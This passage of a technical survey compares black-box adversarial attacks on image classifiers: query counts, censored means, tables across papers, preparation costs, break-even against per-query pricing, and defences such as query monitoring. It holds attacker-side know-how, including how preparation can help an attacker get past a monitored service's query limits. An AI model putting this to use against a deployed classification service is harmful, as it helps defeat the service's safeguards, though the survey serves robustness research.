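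Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive versions of Square Attack on the vision transformer. The first, which averages the outputs from repeated queries, succeeded on 24.0% of images, and the second, which reverses direction when it stalls, succeeded on 30.1%. The ordinary attack succeeded on 33.8%. The first version's lower rate is expected, because gradient confusion always gives the same output for the same image, so repeating a query adds no information. Neither version was designed for this defence, so how well the defence resists a tailored attack remains unknown.

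Gradient confusion left accuracy unchanged and added about 15% to the computing time, but it altered the scores more than any other defence. The absolute changes in the class probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.28 for AAA. This means that an average of 29 percentage points of probability moved from some classes to others. The average total exceeds the limit of 0.5, perhaps because the defence rescales the probabilities after the optimization. Javeri and colleagues don't report calibration error either, but shifts of this size could make the scores much less useful.

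### Monitoring queries

A service can also look for attacks in its record of past queries. The attacks in this report send many slightly different versions of one image, which most customers have little reason to do. The service can compare new images with recent ones, flag unusual runs of similar queries, and then slow down, block or review the account. This requires no change to the classifier or its scores, but the service has to store information about its users' images. It also risks false alarms, for example when a customer uploads successive frames of a video.

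Fu and colleagues point out that detection effectively limits how many queries an attacker can make, so attackers must put fewer queries ahead of speed. A budget of 10,000 or 50,000 queries per image may therefore be unrealistic against a monitored service, and success within the first few dozen queries is a more relevant measure.

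## How the query savings compare

Most papers report the mean number of queries over the images an attack solved, which penalizes an attack for solving hard images. Suppose attack A solves 90 of 100 images with 500 queries each and fails on the other ten. Attack B solves the same 90 with 400 queries each and the other ten with 6,000 each. B does better on every image, but its mean is 960 queries and A's is 500. Moon and colleagues warn of this problem, which arises when a stronger attack solves difficult images shortly before its query budget runs out.

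### Averages that account for failures

Moon and colleagues therefore also average over only the images that NES, the weakest black-box attack in their tests, had solved. With A as the baseline, the example gives an average of 500 queries for A and 400 for B, which is the right order. But this average leaves out the hard images, where attacks often differ most. It also slightly favours NES, because NES uses random directions and the selection keeps the images on which those directions happened to work well.

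A plot of success against budget includes every image. Let *S*(*q*) be the share of images that an attack solves within *q* queries. If each failure counts as the full budget *B*, the mean number of queries is

$$\sum_{q=0}^{B-1}\big(1-S(q)\big),$$

which is the area above the curve. Tariolle and Yger call this kind of average a censored mean. It is still too kind to attacks that often fail, since a failed image would have taken more than *B* queries. The curve also shows when the better choice depends on the budget. In Krone and colleagues' test on a vision transformer, RIBA had a lower median than Square Attack but a higher mean. RIBA was therefore ahead at a budget of about 100 queries and must have fallen behind at some larger one.

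The penalty for failures in Huang and Zhang's tables works differently. If attack *i* has success rate *sᵢ* and a mean of *qᵢ* queries over its successes, its adjusted mean is

$$\tilde q_i=\frac{(s_{\max}-s_i)\,B+s_i\,q_i}{s_{\max}},$$

where *s*ₘₐₓ is the highest success rate in the comparison. In the targeted attacks on VGG19, *B* was 50,000 and TREMBA had the highest success rate, 98.47%. AutoZOOM succeeded on 25.80% of images and has a listed average of 40,195. If that is an adjusted mean, as the paper's description implies, AutoZOOM's successful attacks averaged

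$$\frac{0.9847\times 40{,}195-(0.9847-0.2580)\times 50{,}000}{0.2580}\approx 12{,}600$$

queries. The same calculation turns the 12,283 listed for NES into about 10,800. AutoZOOM's successes therefore took only about 16% more queries than those of NES, and the penalty for failures makes up 92% of its adjusted mean. The lower figure isn't a fair measure of AutoZOOM either, because it covers only a quarter of the images, probably the easier ones.

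The adjusted mean penalizes an attack only for falling short of the best success rate, so TREMBA's failures on VGG19 do not raise its average. If every failure counts as 50,000 queries, TREMBA's average rises from 853 to about 1,600, while NES's rises only to about 12,900. TREMBA's advantage then shrinks from a factor of 14 to 8. The adjusted mean also changes whenever someone adds a more successful attack to the comparison. The censored mean counts every failure and does not depend on which other attacks are compared.

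Tariolle and Yger give their budgets in iterations, which can use different numbers of queries for different attacks. SimBA averages 1.4 to 1.5 queries per iteration, so its 10,000 iterations amount to 14,000 to 15,000 queries, compared with 10,000 for Square Attack. Tariolle and Yger also count one query per iteration for Bandits, although the published attack sends two probes per round.

Some new papers still average query counts over successful attacks only. For example, in Song and colleagues' 2026 comparison on MambaVision, the average for AdvFlow covers 3.4% of the images, while the average for their own attack covers 77.9%.

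### Six attacks on one network

The next table covers untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an ℓ∞ bound of ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. "Re-run" marks a test by a group that did not design the attack. The last column counts each failure as 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Tested by | Failure rate | Mean, successes | Median, successes | Censored mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Ilyas and colleagues | 22.2% | 1,735 | – | 3,570 |
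| NES | Moon and colleagues (re-run) | 19.7% | 1,660 | 900 | 3,300 |
| NES | Cheng and colleagues (re-run) | 12.5% | 1,850 | – | 2,870 |
| NES | Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (re-run) | 26% | 1,536 | – | 3,740 |
| Bandits | Ilyas and colleagues | 4.6% | 1,117 | – | 1,530 |
| Bandits | Moon and colleagues (re-run) | 5.1% | 1,030 | 286 | 1,490 |
| Bandits | Cheng and colleagues (re-run) | 5.3% | 1,099 | – | 1,570 |
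| Bandits | Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (re-run) | 7% | 1,010 | – | 1,640 |
| Bandits | Andriushchenko and colleagues (re-run) | 3.4% | 957 | 218 | 1,260 |
| P-RGF with tiles | Cheng and colleagues | 2.7% | 812 | – | 1,060 |
| Parsimonious | Moon and colleagues | 1.5% | 722 | 237 | 860 |
| SignHunter | Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly | 2% | 579 | – | 770 |
| SignHunter | Andriushchenko and colleagues (re-run) | 1.0% | 471 | 95 | 570 |
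| Square Attack | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 0.3% | 197 | 24 | 230 |

Square Attack needed 13 to 17 times fewer queries than NES and about 6 to 7 times fewer than Bandits, as measured by the censored mean. Krone and colleagues later re-ran Square Attack on Inception-v3 at the same ε and got a similar mean of 221 queries across successful attacks.

In the repeated rows, the censored means for NES, Bandits and SignHunter each vary by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 between groups, so a difference of that size between two papers means little. The groups used different images and settings, and possibly different network weights. Moon and colleagues, for instance, attacked the version distributed with TensorFlow.

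Square Attack also has an advantage in this comparison because it uses a margin loss, whereas Moon and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees only the cross-entropy loss. If switching to cross-entropy raised Square Attack's mean query count by a factor of 1.8, as it did in Tariolle and Yger's test on ResNet-50, Square Attack would still need about half as many queries as Parsimonious.

TREMBA and GFCS have no results at this setting. Huang and Zhang tested TREMBA at ε = 0.05 on four other networks, where its untargeted attacks averaged 8 to 27 queries, against 640 to 850 for NES. NES therefore needed about 30 to 80 times as many queries as TREMBA, well above Square Attack's ratios of 13 to 17. The networks and budgets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an attack with good preparation can save more queries than any that starts from nothing.

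### What each attack needs before its first query

| Attack | Other models | Images | Training | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | none | none | none | step size, probe size, probes per step |
| Bandits | none | none | none | two learning rates, two probe sizes, tile width |
| Parsimonious | none | none | none | starting block size, batch size |
| SignHunter | none | none | none | very few |
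| Square Attack | none | none | none | size of the first squares |
| P-RGF | one or more surrogates | none | none | step size, probes per step |
| GFCS | one or more surrogates | none | none | step length |
| AutoZOOM with autoencoder | none | about 9,000 | one autoencoder | learning rate, weight of the loss |
| TREMBA | four surrogates | 49,000 | 500 passes per generator, one generator per target class | learning rate, probes per step |
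| Meta Attack (CIFAR-10) | three classifiers | 10,000, with gradients | one network | number of pixel values to measure |
| Simulator Attack | 14 to 16 classifiers | 30,000 recorded attacks | 72 hours on one V100 | how often to query the target |
| Contract And Conquer | none | 10,000 to choose from | a new ResNet-18 in each round, for every attacked image | shrinking factor |

Tuning an attack's settings also takes queries. For their CIFAR-10 tests, Moon and colleagues ran a grid search over 135 combinations of settings for NES and another 135 for Bandits. If an attacker tried 135 combinations on 100 images each, at an average of 1,000 queries per image, the search would take 13.5 million queries, far too many to send to the target itself.

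Chistyakova and Pautov's Contract And Conquer needs no advance preparation, but it trains its surrogate for 100 passes in every round of every attack. This training has to be repeated for each image, whereas a TREMBA generator can be reused across many images once it is trained.

### When preparation pays off

Suppose preparation costs *C* dollars, each query costs *p* dollars and the prepared attack saves Δ*q* queries per image. The preparation pays for itself after

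$$N=\frac{C}{p\,\Delta q}$$

images. The next table uses Clarifai's 2018 price of $2.40 per thousand queries and assumes that a graphics processor costs $2 an hour and that the surrogates are free downloads. At that rate, the Simulator's 72 hours cost $144. For TREMBA, the table assumes 100 hours per generator, or $200, which is a guess. The savings count each failure as the full budget.

| Prepared attack and test | Alternative | Queries saved per image | Images to break even |
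|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, CIFAR-100, PyramidNet-272, untargeted ℓ∞ | Bandits | 137 | 440 |
| Simulator, Tiny ImageNet, ResNeXt-101, targeted ℓ2 | Bandits | 1,661 | 37 |
| Simulator, CIFAR-10, PyramidNet-272, untargeted ℓ2 | same attack, untrained simulator | 13 | 4,600 |
| TREMBA, VGG19, target "tench" | NES | 11,255 | 8 |
| TREMBA, VGG19, target "tench" | P-RGF from surrogate's image | 1,387 | 61 |
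| TREMBA, VGG19, untargeted | P-RGF from surrogate's image | 42 | 2,000 |

Whether advance training is worthwhile depends mostly on the method it is compared with. Compared with NES, TREMBA saves enough queries to make up for its training almost immediately. But an attacker who has the surrogates could run P-RGF without any training, and compared with P-RGF, TREMBA needs about 2,000 untargeted attacks to make up for training a generator. The Simulator needs thousands of images to make up for its training, because most of its query savings in the CIFAR-10 test came without advance training.

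The figures for "tench" also assume that every attack targets the same class. Generators for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would cost $200,000, and the attacker would break even with NES only after about 7,400 images.

Query limits can constrain an attacker more than money does. A service that monitors queries for suspicious activity can't detect the attacker's own training runs, so even expensive preparation might be worthwhile for an attacker who can send only 50 queries before the service blocks the account.

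### Independent tests

*Back in Black* covers 20 attacks, seven of which use scores, but it compiles results from the original papers rather than rerunning the attacks. Its figures therefore reflect any favourable settings used in those papers, and its agreement with them does not independently confirm their results. Its main contribution is a framework for deciding which published success rates are comparable, since papers on new attacks often leave out comparisons with the strongest existing ones.

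*BlackboxBench* re-tested attacks by implementing 29 query-based and 30 transfer-based methods in one codebase and running 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. Shared code removes many of the differences that make results in the Inception-v3 table hard to compare, although the choice of settings still matters. Fu and colleagues cite the benchmark for the claim that Square Attack is the strongest score-based attack, but P-RGF ranks above it in the benchmark. In the original papers, P-RGF needed almost five times as many queries as Square Attack on Inception-v3. Better settings, which helped P-RGF greatly in Lord and colleagues' test, may explain part of the reversal.

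Bandits and SignHunter have fallen furthest behind other attacks, and Fu and colleagues dropped both after initial trials. But with only 1,000 queries, both succeeded on at least 98% of images in Javeri and colleagues' ℓ∞ test on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Fu and colleagues give no figures for their trials, so poor settings are as likely as weak attacks to explain why they dropped the two.

Results on vision transformers conflict even more. These are the success rates of Square Attack in three tests from 2026:

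| Test | ε | Budget | Convolutional network | Network with transformer layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariolle and Yger, cross-entropy | 0.031 | 10,000 | ResNet-50, 81% | ViT-B/16, 100% |
| Fu and colleagues | 0.05 | 2,500 | WideResNet-50, 98.4% | MaxViT-T, 84.9% |
| Chistyakova and Pautov | 0.125 | 500 | ResNet-50, 98% | ViT-B, 26% |

The 26% is hard to believe. Krone and colleagues found a median of 102 queries for Square Attack on ViT-B/16 with ε = 0.05, so it succeeded on at least half of the images within about 100 queries. Chistyakova and Pautov allowed perturbations 2.5 times as large, which should make the attack easier. They also list an average of exactly 500 queries for Square Attack on ResNet-50, where it succeeded on 98% of images, although the attack normally stops as soon as it succeeds. The perturbation size they list there, 0.250, is twice the limit they set. Their settings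 or measurements probably differed from those of the usual attack.

The MaxViT-T result is more reliable and suggests that some newer networks take more queries to attack. But MaxViT-T combines convolutions with transformer layers, and the plain transformer in Tariolle and Yger's test was easier to fool than ResNet-50, so being a transformer doesn't seem to protect a network by itself.

### Smooth images, small steps and similar models

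The attacks exploit the smoothness of images, the continuity of the gradient between steps and the similarity between models. Smoothness is the most dependable because exploiting it requires no other model. Tiles cut the RGF estimator's queries by a factor of 1.4 to 2.0 under ℓ2. In Square Attack's own ablation, squares cut queries by a factor of 4.6 compared with scattered pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed the squares for convolutional networks, but Square Attack's success on ViT-B/16 suggests that the advantage extends to other architectures.

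Exploiting the similarity between gradients at successive steps saved fewer queries. In the Bandits paper, reusing the last gradient estimate cut queries by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4. This similarity is less useful to Parsimonious, SignHunter and Square Attack because they keep successful changes in the image itself and never store a gradient estimate.

Exploiting the similarity between surrogate and target models saves the most queries, but these savings are also the least predictable. TREMBA can succeed with a handful of queries on networks like its surrogates, but the savings were much smaller on the newer designs in Song and colleagues' test.

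### Which savings combine

If two methods save queries independently, their factors should multiply. Cheng and colleagues' ℓ2 results make it possible to check this for tiles and a surrogate's gradient, because they tested RGF with neither, with each one alone and with both:

| Target model | Tiles alone | Surrogate alone | Product | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
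| VGG-16 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

On all three networks, combining the two methods saves more queries than either method alone, but the combined reduction factor is smaller than the product of their separate reduction factors. A surrogate's gradient is similar at neighbouring pixels, so it probably supplies some of the same information as the tiles. Every attack also needs a minimum number of steps, which neither method removes.

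An attacker can save more queries by using a surrogate at two stages of the attack than at one. In Huang and Zhang's untargeted test on VGG19, starting from the surrogate's adversarial image cut the queries of NES by a factor of 2.1. Replacing NES with P-RGF cut them by a factor of 3.3, and doing both cut them by a factor of 7.1, close to the product of the separate savings.

The same combination did badly on DenseNet121 at ε = 0.05, where the surrogate's starting image raised P-RGF's adjusted mean from 436 to 1,049 queries. Successful attacks averaged only about 96 queries, but a few attacks got stuck, which lowered the success rate from 100% to 98.1%. The penalty for those failures accounts for 955 of the 1,049 queries. An attacker could limit such failures by returning to the original image when progress stops.

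Yin and colleagues' MCG also works in stages, using a surrogate for the first perturbation and Square Attack for the search that follows.

Other combinations help little because they use the same information twice. One example is adding Tariolle and Yger's early switch to Square Attack when it already uses the margin loss. Adding momentum to the time prior in Bandits should help little for the same reason.

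Two methods can even work against each other. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) describes versions of six score-based attacks that search inside a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. In a small artificial example, a NES attack of this kind fooled the target in only 10% of runs, versus 29% for a transfer attack that sent no queries to guide its search. Each noise-removal step pulled the sample back towards its original class and undid much of the queries' progress.

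### What Contract And Conquer guarantees

Chistyakova and Pautov prove a limit on the number of rounds Contract And Conquer needs to succeed, but only if the attack on the surrogate succeeds in every round. In their proof, the distance between successive attempts shrinks until two are so close that the surrogate must give them the same label. The surrogate has already learned the target's label for the earlier attempt. If that label was correct, the surrogate must also label the new attempt correctly, which contradicts the assumption that the attack on the surrogate succeeds. Under that assumption, the target must therefore have mislabeled an earlier attempt. An attacker who can no longer fool the surrogate has no guarantee of fooling the target.

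With *t* for the factor by which the distance shrinks, the number of rounds needed is

$$R=\frac{\ln(G\epsilon/m)}{\ln(1/t)},$$

rounded up. Here *G* limits how fast the surrogate's scores can change, and *m* is a lower limit on half the gap between its top two scores on the training images. Chistyakova and Pautov set *t* to 0.99 and ε to 0.125 but give no values for *G* and *m*, so their theorem yields no actual number of queries. If *G* were 100 and *m* were 0.1, the formula would give 481 rounds. The attack would then need up to 781 queries, including the 300 for the first training set, or 5,110 if it tested ten images per round, as it did in the experiments.

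The ImageNet experiments allowed 500 queries in total. After the first 300, 20 rounds of ten images remain, and with 20 rounds the guarantee applies only if *G*ε/*m* is at most 1.22. The ratio must be at least 1, because otherwise the surrogate's scores could not change enough within the ε-ball for any attack on it to succeed. The theorem therefore covers almost none of the cases tested, and the 100% success rate is an experimental result.

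Contract And Conquer's reported averages of about 490 queries don't show how quickly the attack first succeeds, because it then uses the remaining queries to look for an adversarial image closer to the original.
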